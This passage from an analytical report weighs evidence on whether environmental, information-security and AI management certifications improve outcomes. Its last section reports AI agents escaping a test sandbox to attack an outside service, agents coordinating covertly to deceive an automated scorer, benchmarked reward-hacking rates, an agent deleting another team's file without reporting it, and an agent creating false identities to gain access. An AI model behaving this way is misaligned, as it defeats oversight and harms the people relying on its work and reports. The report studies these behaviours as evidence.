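Results are more evenly divided among studies that measured pollution or energy use. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 such studies, of which eight reported an improvement, six found no significant difference, and two had mixed results. Four of the six that found no significant difference simply compared averages in samples of no more than 126 firms or plants, which could easily miss a modest effect.

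Later researchers disagree about what some of these studies found. Boiral and colleagues list a study of Quebec paper mills among those that showed no significant improvement in water pollution. Blackman cites the same study as evidence that some types of water pollution increased, and *Greener standards, cleaner production?* reports that one type fell significantly.

#### American factories

The best-known favourable results come from the political scientists Potoski and Prakash. Their 2005 paper, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 US facilities subject to clean air rules, 151 of which held ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. They calculated from government records that the certified facilities were out of compliance for 11.4% of 2000 and 2001, compared with 12.5% for the others.

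The estimated effect is much larger. Potoski and Prakash modelled which facilities would seek a certificate and used the result to correct for selection when they compared compliance. They also accounted for each facility's size, inspections and compliance record in 1995 and 1996. They concluded that certification reduced the share of time facilities spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 14 points.

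This implies that the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without their certificates, much more than the uncertified ones. That is possible, because facilities with middling records were the most likely to seek certification. But the estimate depends on how well the model corrects for differences the researchers couldn't observe. It assumes that the amount a facility pollutes affects its compliance only by influencing whether it seeks a certificate. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that the rules mostly govern equipment and reporting, not amounts. They say the result doesn't depend on this assumption, but without it the correction relies on an assumption about how the unobserved differences are distributed. They also had no data on other voluntary schemes the facilities might have joined. The study therefore supports the view that certification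 improves compliance, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

*Covenants with weak swords*, a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. This result is more surprising because the standard's monitoring and sanctions are weak, as the title suggests.

A larger American study by King and colleagues, however, followed 7,899 facilities from 1995 to 2001 and found no significant relationship between certification and better performance on toxic releases. According to Blackman's summary of their results, facilities that adopted an environmental management system reduced their toxic emissions, but certifying the system brought no further reduction. If that is right, a company could get the same reduction without paying for an audit. The prospect of a certificate may still persuade some companies to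 set up a system.

#### Fines in Mexico

Blackman's study covered 80,611 private-sector plants in Mexico, of which 298 obtained a certificate between 1999 and 2009. About 34% of the certified plants had received at least one fine from the federal environmental regulator since 1992, compared with under 2% of the others. A fine in the previous three years roughly doubled a plant's chance of seeking certification, even after Blackman controlled for its size, industry, location and foreign trade.

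He then matched each certified plant with similar uncertified ones. After certification, the regulator fined both groups equally often. The dirtier plants may have wanted a certificate to show the regulator that they were reforming, but their later record showed no sign of reform.

Fines are rare, so Blackman's study could have missed a moderate improvement. The certified plants received 209 fines in 18 years. Most were certified in 2004 or 2005, so at that rate they would have received roughly 50 fines between certification and the end of 2009. A 20% fall would remove about ten, not much more than the usual chance variation of seven. The study therefore rules out only a large and lasting effect.

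#### Swedish manufacturers

Zobel's *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* (2016) dealt with selection differently. Over 12 years, it followed 66 Swedish manufacturers with a management system based on the standard and 50 without one, and tested whether certified firms began to improve faster than before.

A firm that was already improving would probably have continued to improve without certification. Suppose a certified firm cut its energy use by 2% a year before certification and by 3% a year afterwards, while an uncertified firm went from 1% to 2% over the same period. The certified firm improved more in both periods, but both firms' rates rose by one percentage point, so on this measure certification made no difference.

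Zobel compared certified and uncertified firms in six environmental areas and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. Certified firms appeared to do better on energy and waste, and uncertified firms on air emissions, but these differences could be due to chance. The study is good evidence against a large benefit across all six areas, though with only 116 firms it can't rule out a small one.

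#### When one objective harms another

A single verdict on whether certification "works" can also hide a trade-off. According to *Greener standards, cleaner production?*, Jeong and Lee studied 2,690 South Korean plants and found that certification improved the plants' pollution record but made them less energy-efficient. Certified plants had installed more environmental equipment, which took energy to run. Whether certification succeeded therefore depends on whether a plant had chosen clean air or energy savings as its objective.

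Companies may also prefer objectives that outsiders will notice. *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* argues that firms, regulators and environmental groups pay more attention to visible pollution, so certification should reduce air pollution more than water pollution, which is less visible. The table above fits this idea, though only six of the papers covered water. The clinics' supplier would have a similar reason to choose objectives that look good in a sales brochure.

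### Symbolic adoption

Some of the disagreement may arise because certified companies do very different things. Boiral and colleagues found 11 papers that described symbolic adoption. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) is the most direct test of whether symbolic adoption affects pollution.

Aravind and Christmann compared 72 facilities in the United States, some certified and some not, using an index of toxic emissions, and found no significant difference between the two groups. They then divided the certified facilities by how well they had implemented the standard. Only those that had implemented it well had better environmental performance than the uncertified facilities.

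Differences between certified factories could explain why an average effect is hard to find. If half of all certified factories cut their emissions by 20% and the other half changed nothing, the average fall would be 10%, which would probably be too small to detect in a study of 72 facilities. A customer who saw only the certificate could not tell whether a factory had cut its emissions.

The comparison does not prove that careful implementation caused the lower emissions. A capable manager might run the management system properly and also keep the pipes from leaking, and would have prevented the leaks even without the system. The comparison also covered few facilities, so the subgroups were small. The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on certificates, because the certificate did not show what set the better facilities apart.

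#### Daily use and reported improvement

A survey of certificate holders gives a better idea of how common superficial adoption is. *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?* (Yin and Schmeidler, 2008) reports on a questionnaire sent to 3,196 American certificate holders in 2005 and 2006. About 13% replied, mostly through their environmental managers.

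About 40% of the facilities had built the standard into their daily operations to a large or very large extent, while about 11% admitted making little or no effort to do so. The true share making little or no effort is probably higher, since environmental managers have reason to praise their own systems and the least interested companies were presumably the least likely to reply.

Facilities that used ISO 14001 more in daily work reported more environmental improvement. With both rated on five-point scales, each additional point for daily use was associated with about 0.2 points more improvement. The link was stronger, at about 0.3 points, for facilities that set clear performance goals, measured their progress and made sure they met the goals. The standard lets each company decide how far to do this. This suggests that a company gains more from a management system if it adds something like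 an outcome test.

The main weakness is that the same person usually rated both the effort and the result. A cheerful manager might score both high, and a disillusioned one might score both low. Yin and Schmeidler ran a statistical check and found no sign of a serious problem, but such a check can miss a general tendency to answer favorably. They had also planned to use the government's register of toxic releases, but most respondents skipped the question that would have identified their facility in it.

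Their scoring of improvement also has the problem of self-chosen objectives. They counted only the areas that a facility had adopted as goals, because some areas do not apply to every industry. The paint factory could therefore get the highest score for using less water and more recycled cardboard if it had never made solvent vapour a goal.

Official registers do not depend on managers' opinions, but they still rely partly on self-reporting. American facilities submit their own figures to the register of toxic releases, and the false readings from pollution auditors in Gujarat show that even outsiders' measurements need checking. Still, an inspector can test a reported tonnage, whereas nobody can easily check a manager's impression that the site has become "greener".

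### Energy use at large companies

*Greener standards, cleaner production?* also presents a new analysis of 512 multinational companies between 2013 and 2022. It measures certification as the share of a company's facilities that hold ISO 14001 certificates. The average share was 51%, and about a third of the sample had no certified facilities. The data come from a commercial database that draws on company reports and regulatory filings.

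Companies with a larger share of certified facilities used less energy per unit of output, emitted less greenhouse gas per unit of energy, and got more of their energy from renewable sources. The estimates imply that a company going from no certified facilities to full certification would use about 16% less energy per unit of output in the same year. Emissions per unit of fossil energy did not fall significantly, which suggests that the companies' emissions fell mainly because they switched to renewables.

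The study's long-run figures are not believable if taken literally. The study estimates that energy use per unit of output eventually falls by 5.26% for each extra percentage point of certified facilities, which implies a fall of more than 99% for a company that goes from having no certified facilities to having all of them certified. The estimate is unreliable because the calculation divides the first-year effect by 0.034, a number so small and uncertain that a slight error in it changes the result enormously.

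The favourable results also depend heavily on the statistical method. In simpler models that ignored a company's past energy use, certification was not significantly linked to energy use, total emissions or renewables. The researchers argue that these models are biased, because a factory's energy use this year depends mostly on equipment it bought earlier, and because past performance may influence the decision to certify. This is a good reason to prefer their method. But simpler models that included past performance mostly showed no significant link either, and the researchers describe their results as associations instead of proof of cause.

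The sample may also overstate the standard's usual benefits, because it consists of large listed companies that can afford to implement it properly. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied toxic releases from American makers of transport equipment and likewise found signs of a benefit for large firms. Smaller companies have less money and fewer specialists, so they may be more likely to adopt the standard symbolically.

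### Why national figures cannot settle the question

The most widely publicised recent finding compares 83 countries using data from 1999 to 2022. The Standards Council of Canada released the preliminary results in April 2026, as ISO published a new edition of ISO 14001. A 1% increase in certificates was associated with 0.14% lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP, according to *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), a summary from Estonia's standards organisation, EVS. PR Newswire's *New global research highlights significant environmental benefit of ISO 14001* (2026) calls the link a "strong and statistically solid correlation".

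If the relationship held for larger changes, a country that doubled its certificates would emit about 9% less per unit of GDP. The Standards Council of Canada has an interest in this result because it accredits the bodies that certify companies to ISO 14001, according to its *environmental management systems* page. The figures may still be right, but this interest is a reason to wait for the full analysis.

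Even an accurate correlation between countries cannot show how certification affects individual firms. Suppose that over ten years one country doubles its number of certificates and replaces its coal power stations with wind farms, while a second country does neither. Emissions per unit of GDP fall in the first country and stay level in the second, so more certificates correlate with lower emissions. That correlation would appear even if every certified factory in the first country burned as much fuel as before.

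Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as income or the strength of regulation, but not for everything that changes as a country's economy modernises. A national total also doesn't show which factories produced the emissions. Researchers would need a difference-in-differences comparison of individual factories to measure the certificate's effect.

Simple arithmetic also suggests that the 0.14% cannot all come from newly certified sites. If certified sites produce 10% of a country's emissions and the new sites are of average size, 1% more certificates would cover another 0.1% of national emissions. Even if the new sites stopped emitting entirely, the national total would fall by only 0.1%. Certified companies may also press their suppliers to pollute less, but researchers can't use the national figures to separate that effect from a change in energy policy.

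According to EVS, the Canadian study found the strongest results in countries with stronger governance and better enforcement. The earlier *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, which covered 159 countries from 1991 to 2005, instead linked certificates to lower sulphur dioxide emissions in countries with less stringent environmental regulations. The two studies measured different pollutants in different periods, so both could be right. Certification might make up for weak laws on a visible pollutant such as sulphur dioxide, but depend on strong institutions to reduce invisible greenhouse gases. Each study may also have picked up other changes in those countries at the time.

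## Outcomes of information security certification

The clinics' patients type their symptoms into the assistant, so its supplier holds records that criminals could steal. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, sets out how a company should protect such records. Like ISO 14001, it lets the company decide much of what it will do. Security differs from pollution control, however, because attackers search for whatever a company forgot to protect.

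### Controls the company chooses and controls the scheme fixes

ISO/IEC 27001 has the same structure as ISO/IEC 42001. The company identifies what could expose its information, corrupt it or make it unavailable, judges how serious each risk is, and chooses controls to reduce it. *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001* (Mirtsch, 2023) describes a two-stage audit like the one for ISO/IEC 42001, in which the auditor checks the company's documents and then its practice. The auditor does not have to try to break into the company's systems.

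Suppose the clinics' supplier keeps copies of patients' messages on an old server. The supplier rates the server as low risk because few employees use it, and a senior manager agrees to postpone its software updates until spring. An auditor might question the rating. But because the company has assessed the risk, recorded its decision and named someone responsible, she could well find no nonconformity even though the server still has a security flaw.

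The server might also fall outside the certificate. Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues (2021) surveyed German companies in *Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies*. Of the 125 certified companies that answered, only 54 had certified the whole organisation, while 61 had certified just their IT.

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, fixes the controls instead. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, describes five areas:

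- *firewalls*, so that outsiders can reach only the services they need;
- *secure configuration*, which includes switching off functions that nobody uses;
- *access control*, so that each person can open only what the job requires;
- *malware protection*, which stops harmful software from running;
- *security updates*, which close known flaws once a fix exists.

Under this scheme, the supplier would have to install the available updates on its old server, whatever its own risk assessment said.

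| | ISO/IEC 27001 | Cyber Essentials | Cyber Essentials Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the controls | The company | The scheme | The scheme |
| What the assessor does | Reads documents and audits practice | Reviews the company's self-assessment | Also tests a sample of its systems |
| How long the certificate lasts | Usually three years, with surveillance audits | One year | One year |

The basic level relies heavily on the company's honesty. Only the Plus level adds something close to an outcome test, and about a third of the 31,294 organisations certified in the year to February 2024 had reached it.

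### Share prices and managers' opinions

Much of the research on ISO/IEC 27001 measures what people think of the certificate. Some researchers infer this from share prices by comparing a company's return around the time of certification with the return they would have expected given the wider market's performance.

In *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* (2019), Deane and colleagues studied 111 public announcements of certification in the United States and found that share prices rose by an average of 0.72% over the day of the announcement and the day before. By contrast, in *The stock market impact of information security investments* (2019), Malliouris and Simpson found below-normal returns for 76 certifications around the world. They also found that investors reacted positively to 145 Cyber Essentials certificates awarded to large British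 companies.

These results are weak evidence about security, because even well-informed investors can't see whether a company's old servers have been updated. Many UK government departments buy only from suppliers with Cyber Essentials, so investors may have been pleased about the prospect of government contracts. Malliouris and Simpson suggest that a certificate can also worry investors, who may expect further costs or suspect that the company has had a breach it didn't publicise.

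Managers have inside knowledge of their company's security, but they are also judging their own work. In a survey, 125 German companies rated the effects of certification from 1 to 5, usually through the person responsible for information security. "Reduced risk for incidents" averaged 4.03, lower internal costs from incidents 2.56, and lower insurance premiums 1.84. If certification had clearly reduced incidents, one would expect both costs and premiums to fall. However, premiums may lag behind, and a company that rarely had incidents before had few costs to save.

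### Whether certified companies have fewer breaches

Figures from Mirtsch's 2023 survey suggest that organisations that had adopted the information security standard had more security breaches than the other respondents, although Mirtsch's article says they had fewer. The review *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026) repeats the article's claim, but applies it to certified organisations. The table compares adopters with everyone else in the survey.

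| | Had an incident | Had none | Did not know or did not answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted ISO/IEC 27001 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 53 |
| Had not adopted it | 28 | 72 | 27 | 127 |

Adopters were more likely than non-adopters to report an incident (30% compared with 22%), although fewer of them did so (16 compared with 28). Among those who gave a definite answer, the figures were 47% and 28%.

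This doesn't mean that the standard causes breaches. Nearly half of the adopters had more than 1,000 employees, and large organisations attract more attacks. Some may also have adopted the standard because of the incident they reported, but the survey didn't record which came first. Only 20 of the 53 adopters held a certificate. The survey therefore can't show whether the standard increases or reduces breaches, and it doesn't support the claim that certified companies have fewer of them.

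A study by Øyvind Toftegaard of Norwegian electricity grid operators comes closer, because it looked at their technical security. According to his page at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), the analysis predicts that certification helps small operators, is inconclusive for medium-sized ones and indicates a negative effect for large ones. Small operators may benefit because they had more basic work left to do. It is less clear why certification would harm large operators, and the negative result may reflect which of them chose to certify. Better technical security also does not guarantee fewer breaches.

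No credible study links ISO/IEC 27001 certificates to fewer breaches. This is weak evidence that the certificates have no effect, because hardly anyone has tested their effect properly. To do so, a researcher would need to know which companies were certified, when, for which parts of the business, and what breaches they had before and after.

Selection effects would complicate even that study. Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind (2025) analysed the spread of the standard across 128 countries and suggest that organisations use the certificate as a signal, especially where regulation is less strict. A company that needs to reassure foreign customers may already take more care than other local companies, or it may have more security problems to conceal.

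### Firms that buy locks after a burglary

The best evidence that security measures reduce incidents concerns individual controls, not certificates. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, used a compulsory government survey of Israeli businesses with more than ten employees, carried out in 2020 and 2021. They analysed 993 firms. The survey listed 20 controls, of which the average firm had 15, and the researchers picked out six basic ones:

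- strong passwords;
- up-to-date systems;
- two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password;
- malware detection;
- software that its maker still supports;
- encryption.

In a simple comparison that adjusted for size, industry and internet use, firms with all six basic controls were 9.5 percentage points more likely to have dealt with an attack in the past year. Some firms had presumably added the controls after an attack, and others because they knew they were likely targets. The survey recorded which controls a firm had but not when it introduced them.

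#### What an instrumental variable does

Suppose the government had sent a free security kit to half of all firms, chosen by lottery. The winners would have more controls than the losers by luck, so earlier attacks could not explain the difference. If the kit made winners 30 percentage points more likely to have the controls and 6 points less likely to have an incident, the controls would have cut the risk by 20 points among firms that adopted them because of the kit (6 divided by 0.30).

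An instrumental variable can substitute for that lottery if it changes whether firms adopt the controls and has no other connection with whether they suffer an incident. Gandal and colleagues used guidance that Israel's National Cyber Directorate had issued in June 2017, well before the incidents counted in the survey. All 993 firms knew of the guidance, and 384 said they had fully implemented it.

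Those 384 firms were 15.4 percentage points more likely than the rest to have all six basic controls, after allowing for size and other differences. The published estimates imply that they were about 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident. Dividing 5.8 by 0.154 gives the estimated effect of having all six controls, a 38-point reduction in the chance of an incident. For large, high-revenue firms that sold online and used cloud services, the researchers estimate that the controls cut that chance from 80% to 42%.

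#### How far to trust the result

A reduction is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. The usual margin of error runs from a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5. If the controls did nothing, chance would produce a result at least this far from zero about 9% of the time.

The bigger doubt is about the assumption of a lottery, because firms chose for themselves whether to implement the guidance. Gandal and colleagues interpret that choice as a sign of vigilance. A vigilant firm may also train its staff better or respond faster to a warning. Some of the reductions attributed to the six controls would then have other causes.

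Among firms in Gandal and colleagues' study that had all six controls, 47% of those that had implemented the guidance reported an incident, against 65% of those that had not. Gandal and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, since the second group probably added some controls after an attack. They may be right, but the gap would also appear if vigilance protected firms in ways that the list of controls didn't capture. That would count in favor of ISO/IEC 27001, because a management system is supposed to make a company more vigilant.

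The researchers acknowledge that their instrument is imperfect, but they worry mainly that it underestimates the benefit, because some firms may have implemented the guidance in response to an attack. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the one in the opposite direction.

The study's outcome is also broader than a breach, because firms reported whether they had handled any attack, including failed attempts. Only about 10% of the firms that had handled an attack reported any harm. Controls that stop attempts before anyone has to deal with them are useful, but the study can't show how many thefts or shutdowns they prevented.

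### The insurance figures for Cyber Essentials

The evaluation by Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a Cyber Essentials certificate and 516 that never had. It relied mostly on opinions rather than comparing the two groups' breaches, because successful attacks are infrequent and organisations are reluctant to disclose them. For example, 82% of the certified group were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats.

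Certification bodies forwarded the survey to their own clients, so the most satisfied clients may have been the most likely to receive it and reply. Pye Tait Consulting also could not match the certified and uncertified organisations in detail. It cautions that uncertified organisations may have overrated their own security, which would make the certified group look less secure by comparison than it was.

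The figure officials quote most often is about insurance claims. The evaluation reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same insurance policy. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which oversees the scheme, later raised the figure to 92%, which it attributes to the provider of the free insurance included with certification. In The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, the cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark cites the same figure and concludes that "Cyber Essentials is working."

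The conclusion goes too far even if the count of claims is exactly right, because organisations that seek a certificate may already be more careful. The certified group's own answers suggest this. Asked to rate from 1 to 10 how fully they would have put each set of controls in place without the scheme, they gave average scores between 8.4 and 9.2. If those answers are accurate, the scheme changed little and most of the gap in claims is a selection effect. But Pye Tait Consulting suspects that some organisations overstated what they would have done, in which case the scheme may account for more of the gap.

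The insurance may add to the gap. A company that pays for cover may expect to need it, while one that received cover free with a certificate might forget to claim. The provider and the NCSC both have an interest in the scheme's success, and readers can't tell from a percentage alone how many claims it is based on. Another NCSC document presents the figure under the heading "92% more resilient", but companies can make fewer claims without being more resilient, and nobody has shown that the certificate caused the difference.

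Critics should be equally careful with national totals. British organisations were suffering record numbers of attacks when the minister spoke, according to The Record, but fewer than 1% of eligible organisations were certified, so even a perfect scheme would hardly have changed the total.

A better test is possible because 35% of the certified organisations got the certificate mainly to qualify for government contracts. Researchers could compare claims at these suppliers before and after the certification requirement applied to them with claims at similar companies that were never subject to it. The reluctant suppliers would be especially informative, since they did not volunteer out of concern for security.

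### An opponent who looks for the gap

Partial success is worth less in information security than in workplace safety. A factory that puts guards on 990 of its 1,000 saws removes the danger from nearly all of them, but when a company updates 990 of its 1,000 computers, an attacker with a scanning program can look for the other ten. A score of 99% therefore overstates how safe the company is, although good controls elsewhere may limit what the attacker can reach from those ten.

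Attackers also react to what companies do, which can distort even a careful comparison. Suppose criminals breach 10 of every 100 companies in each of two equally large groups. One group gets certified and becomes harder to break into, so the criminals spend more time on the other. The next year they breach 8 in 100 certified companies and 12 in 100 uncertified ones. Difference-in-differences puts the benefit of certification at four fewer breaches per 100 companies, but the certified group had only two fewer per 100, and the total number of breaches didn't change.

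Breaches are also hard to count. A certified company that monitors its network may detect an intruder that another company would miss, and so appear less secure. Companies that detect a breach also have reasons not to disclose it. Özmen and colleagues found 46 press releases announcing ISO/IEC 27001 certificates among large Finnish technology companies, but the companies rarely mentioned attacks or data breaches in their public statements.

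Like workplace deaths, serious breaches are too rare for many studies to detect a modest effect. If about 10% of the Israeli firms that handled an attack suffered harm, the sample of 993 firms contained only about 46 that were harmed.

### Prescribed controls or a certified process

A company can evidently hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate while lacking measures that the British government considers basic, which supports the case for prescribed controls. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 53 organisations had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not the less demanding Cyber Essentials certificate, and 42% of them said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. That is only about 22 organisations, and they were describing themselves. Some may have had a good reason to do without a control, or may have left part of the business outside their ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

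Technical studies support the controls themselves. Such and colleagues (2015), cited by Pye Tait Consulting, analysed 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the Cyber Essentials controls dealt with 99% of them. In 2019, they examined 20 small and medium-sized companies and found 137 flaws that affected at least one of them. The controls fully dealt with 69% of these flaws and partly with another 29%. These studies show what the controls can do when people apply them properly, but they don't show that certified companies do so.

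Supporters of a certified process reply that a fixed list goes out of date, which is a serious objection when attackers adapt, but the list can be updated. Cyber Essentials reviews its controls every year, so one group of specialists can update the requirements for thousands of small companies that employ no specialist. ISO/IEC 27001 leaves each company to notice new threats itself, and a careless company may review its risks on schedule without noticing any.

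The argument for a process is stronger for unusual risks. Cyber Essentials covers common attacks but, according to the evaluation, does not address advanced attacks aimed at a particular organisation. A company that holds records of thousands of medical conversations may face such attacks. It would need a risk assessment to work out who might want the records and what else could go wrong.

Prescribed controls also depend on a process. One large company told Pye Tait Consulting that it had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life, and that without Cyber Essentials nobody would have monitored them. The company found the problem through a rule about updates, but someone still had to maintain a list of machines and replace the old ones. Toftegaard likewise concludes, in a doctoral thesis on the electricity sector, that regulators should include both managerial and technical requirements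 and vary them with company size.

On present evidence, a small company with little money for security would do better to start with prescribed controls and pay someone to test them. A larger one has more reason to add a management system, provided the system doesn't exempt it from basic controls. Outside tests should matter in both cases. Gandal and colleagues describe research by Liu and colleagues (2015), who combined visible faults in organisations' networks with signs of malicious traffic and could predict, without access to any organisation's policies, which ones would later report a data breach.

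The clinics' supplier could use the same approach to protect patients' records, but it would only partly work for the advice its assistant gives. Security specialists know that an update will close a particular flaw, but no one has a comparable list of five measures that will make a language model's medical advice safe. A scheme for AI would therefore have to prescribe tests and limits on failure, and leave developers to find the fixes.

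## What process certificates show about frontier AI developers

The clinics' supplier licenses the model behind its assistant from a frontier developer and can't inspect how that developer trained it. Several frontier developers hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but most of the scopes they publish name products and don't make clear whether an auditor examined how the company trains its models or uses them in-house.

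### Who holds a certificate

The table lists the main developers known to be certified, by the date of the award or its announcement.

| Company | Date | Certification body | Published scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | August 2024 | China Quality Certification Centre (CQC) | No details |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | November 2024 | Schellman | Four services at first, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models |
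| Google | December 2024 | Not named | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman | Its "AI management system" |
| Microsoft | March 2025 | Mastermind, for some products | Microsoft 365 Copilot at first, eight products by May 2026 |
| Huawei | March 2026 | SGS | Five business areas, including cloud services and cars |

CQC (2024) issued its first certificate of this kind to Alibaba Cloud. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* states that the company's certificate covers a specified list of services, and Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* reports that the auditors had no findings when they returned in November 2025. Manfra (2024) announced Google's certificate. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists what the certificate covers and states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

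It is unclear whether OpenAI holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, doesn't list it for any product, and OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes four other ISO certifications. But StackPosture, a website that tracks software vendors' certificates, recorded ISO/IEC 42001 on the same portal on 10 June. The July list also omits two security certifications that the portal mentions, so the absence of ISO/IEC 42001 from the list is weak evidence that OpenAI lacks it.

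xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) names ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that the company "references". This is a much weaker claim than certification. Meta doesn't appear to have announced a certificate. It is less clear whether Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot hold one.

### Products, training and internal use

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a certified product that runs on models trained by other companies. The default is OpenAI's GPT-5, and customers can also choose Anthropic's Claude models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test*, Microsoft widened the choice of models after the first certification, and the 2026 audit still recorded no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement. Microsoft could have got that result by following its own procedure for adding models, which includes security and privacy reviews of the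 suppliers. But the audit concerned how Microsoft manages Copilot, and would not normally cover how OpenAI trained GPT-5.

Microsoft's other certificates follow the same pattern. Microsoft says Mastermind certified Security Copilot and the models Microsoft offers through its Azure cloud service. CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem* lists the eight certified products, including tools for programmers and radiologists.

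The question matters more for Anthropic because it trains its own models. Anthropic (2025) describes policies for how it designs, develops and deploys AI systems, which suggests the certificate covers some of the work before release. But Anthropic also lists the certificate in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and directs consumer users to a separate one. Neither text says whether auditors examined training runs or the models Anthropic's own staff use. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the listing but gives no scope.

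A certificate can cover model development. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models. SGS (2026) says that its auditors assessed Huawei's practices from data collection and model training to operation. SGS wrote this in a press release about a client, so it is evidence of what the audit included, but not of how thorough it was.

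A certificate that covers only products would also miss failures that happen before a product exists. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped the isolated system they were supposed to work in and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI's information security certificate covers its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, so it may not have covered agents taking a test.

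Some certification bodies acknowledge these limits. EY CertifyPoint (2026), which certifies Google Cloud's quality management under ISO 9001, states that its certificate does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". The statement concerns a different standard, but AI customers would be wise to read an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate the same way.

### Certificates beside measured behaviour

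On 1 December 2026 the safety testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Faisal, the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

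| Developer | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unclear | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Anthropic | Yes | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Google | Yes, for certain products | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | None known | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the same rates for the best and worst models and adds that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also did badly.

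The largest gap within one company is between Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google already held its certificate when it released both, so the certificate can't be the reason one cheats about eight times as often as the other. Smaller gaps may not mean much. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of OpenAI's best model.

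An earlier test put the developers in a different order. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published results for five models that had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated computer systems. All five broke the rules, for example by searching the internet for the answer (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Anthropic's two in 7.8% to 9.1% (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). These were older models on different tasks, so both sets of results can be right. If OpenAI has no certificate, supporters of certification could cite the July results and critics the December ones.

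In August the institute published a further test, which used agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TIC's en la Web's *Los agentes de OpenAI y Anthropic ya mintieron en una prueba* (2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's model. One agent created false identities online to deceive a person and get access it wasn't supposed to have. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker treats the episode as part of a growing problem of control.

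Anthropic, a certified company, made the model that took the 17 actions. Nobody can estimate from these tests how many the model would have taken if Anthropic had never sought a certificate, so the actions don't show that the certificate is worthless.

### Too few companies to compare

Gray Swan's figures show how fragile any comparison between certified and uncertified developers would be. If OpenAI is counted as uncertified, the lowest rates in the table for each developer average about 6% for the two certified companies and about 26% for the other two. This difference depends entirely on xAI, because OpenAI, the other uncertified developer, has the best result of the four.

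Even if the two certified companies in a group of four took the top two places, this would be weak evidence that certification changes behavior, since chance alone would produce that result one time in six. Real comparisons are weaker still, because these companies also differ in their training methods, their staff and how recently they released each model.

There is also no measurement from before certification. Anthropic announced its certificate almost two years before Gray Swan launched the tracker, and every Anthropic and Google model in the table is newer than its developer's certificate. Researchers could run today's tests on models from 2024, but so much else about training has changed since then that they could not isolate the certificate's effect.

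Microsoft may be a better case to study because it has certified its products at different times. A researcher with access to its fault records could use difference-in-differences to compare certified products with those still awaiting certification. But this would test how Microsoft manages its products, and would provide little evidence about how a frontier developer trains a model.

### Why a frontier developer is not like a factory

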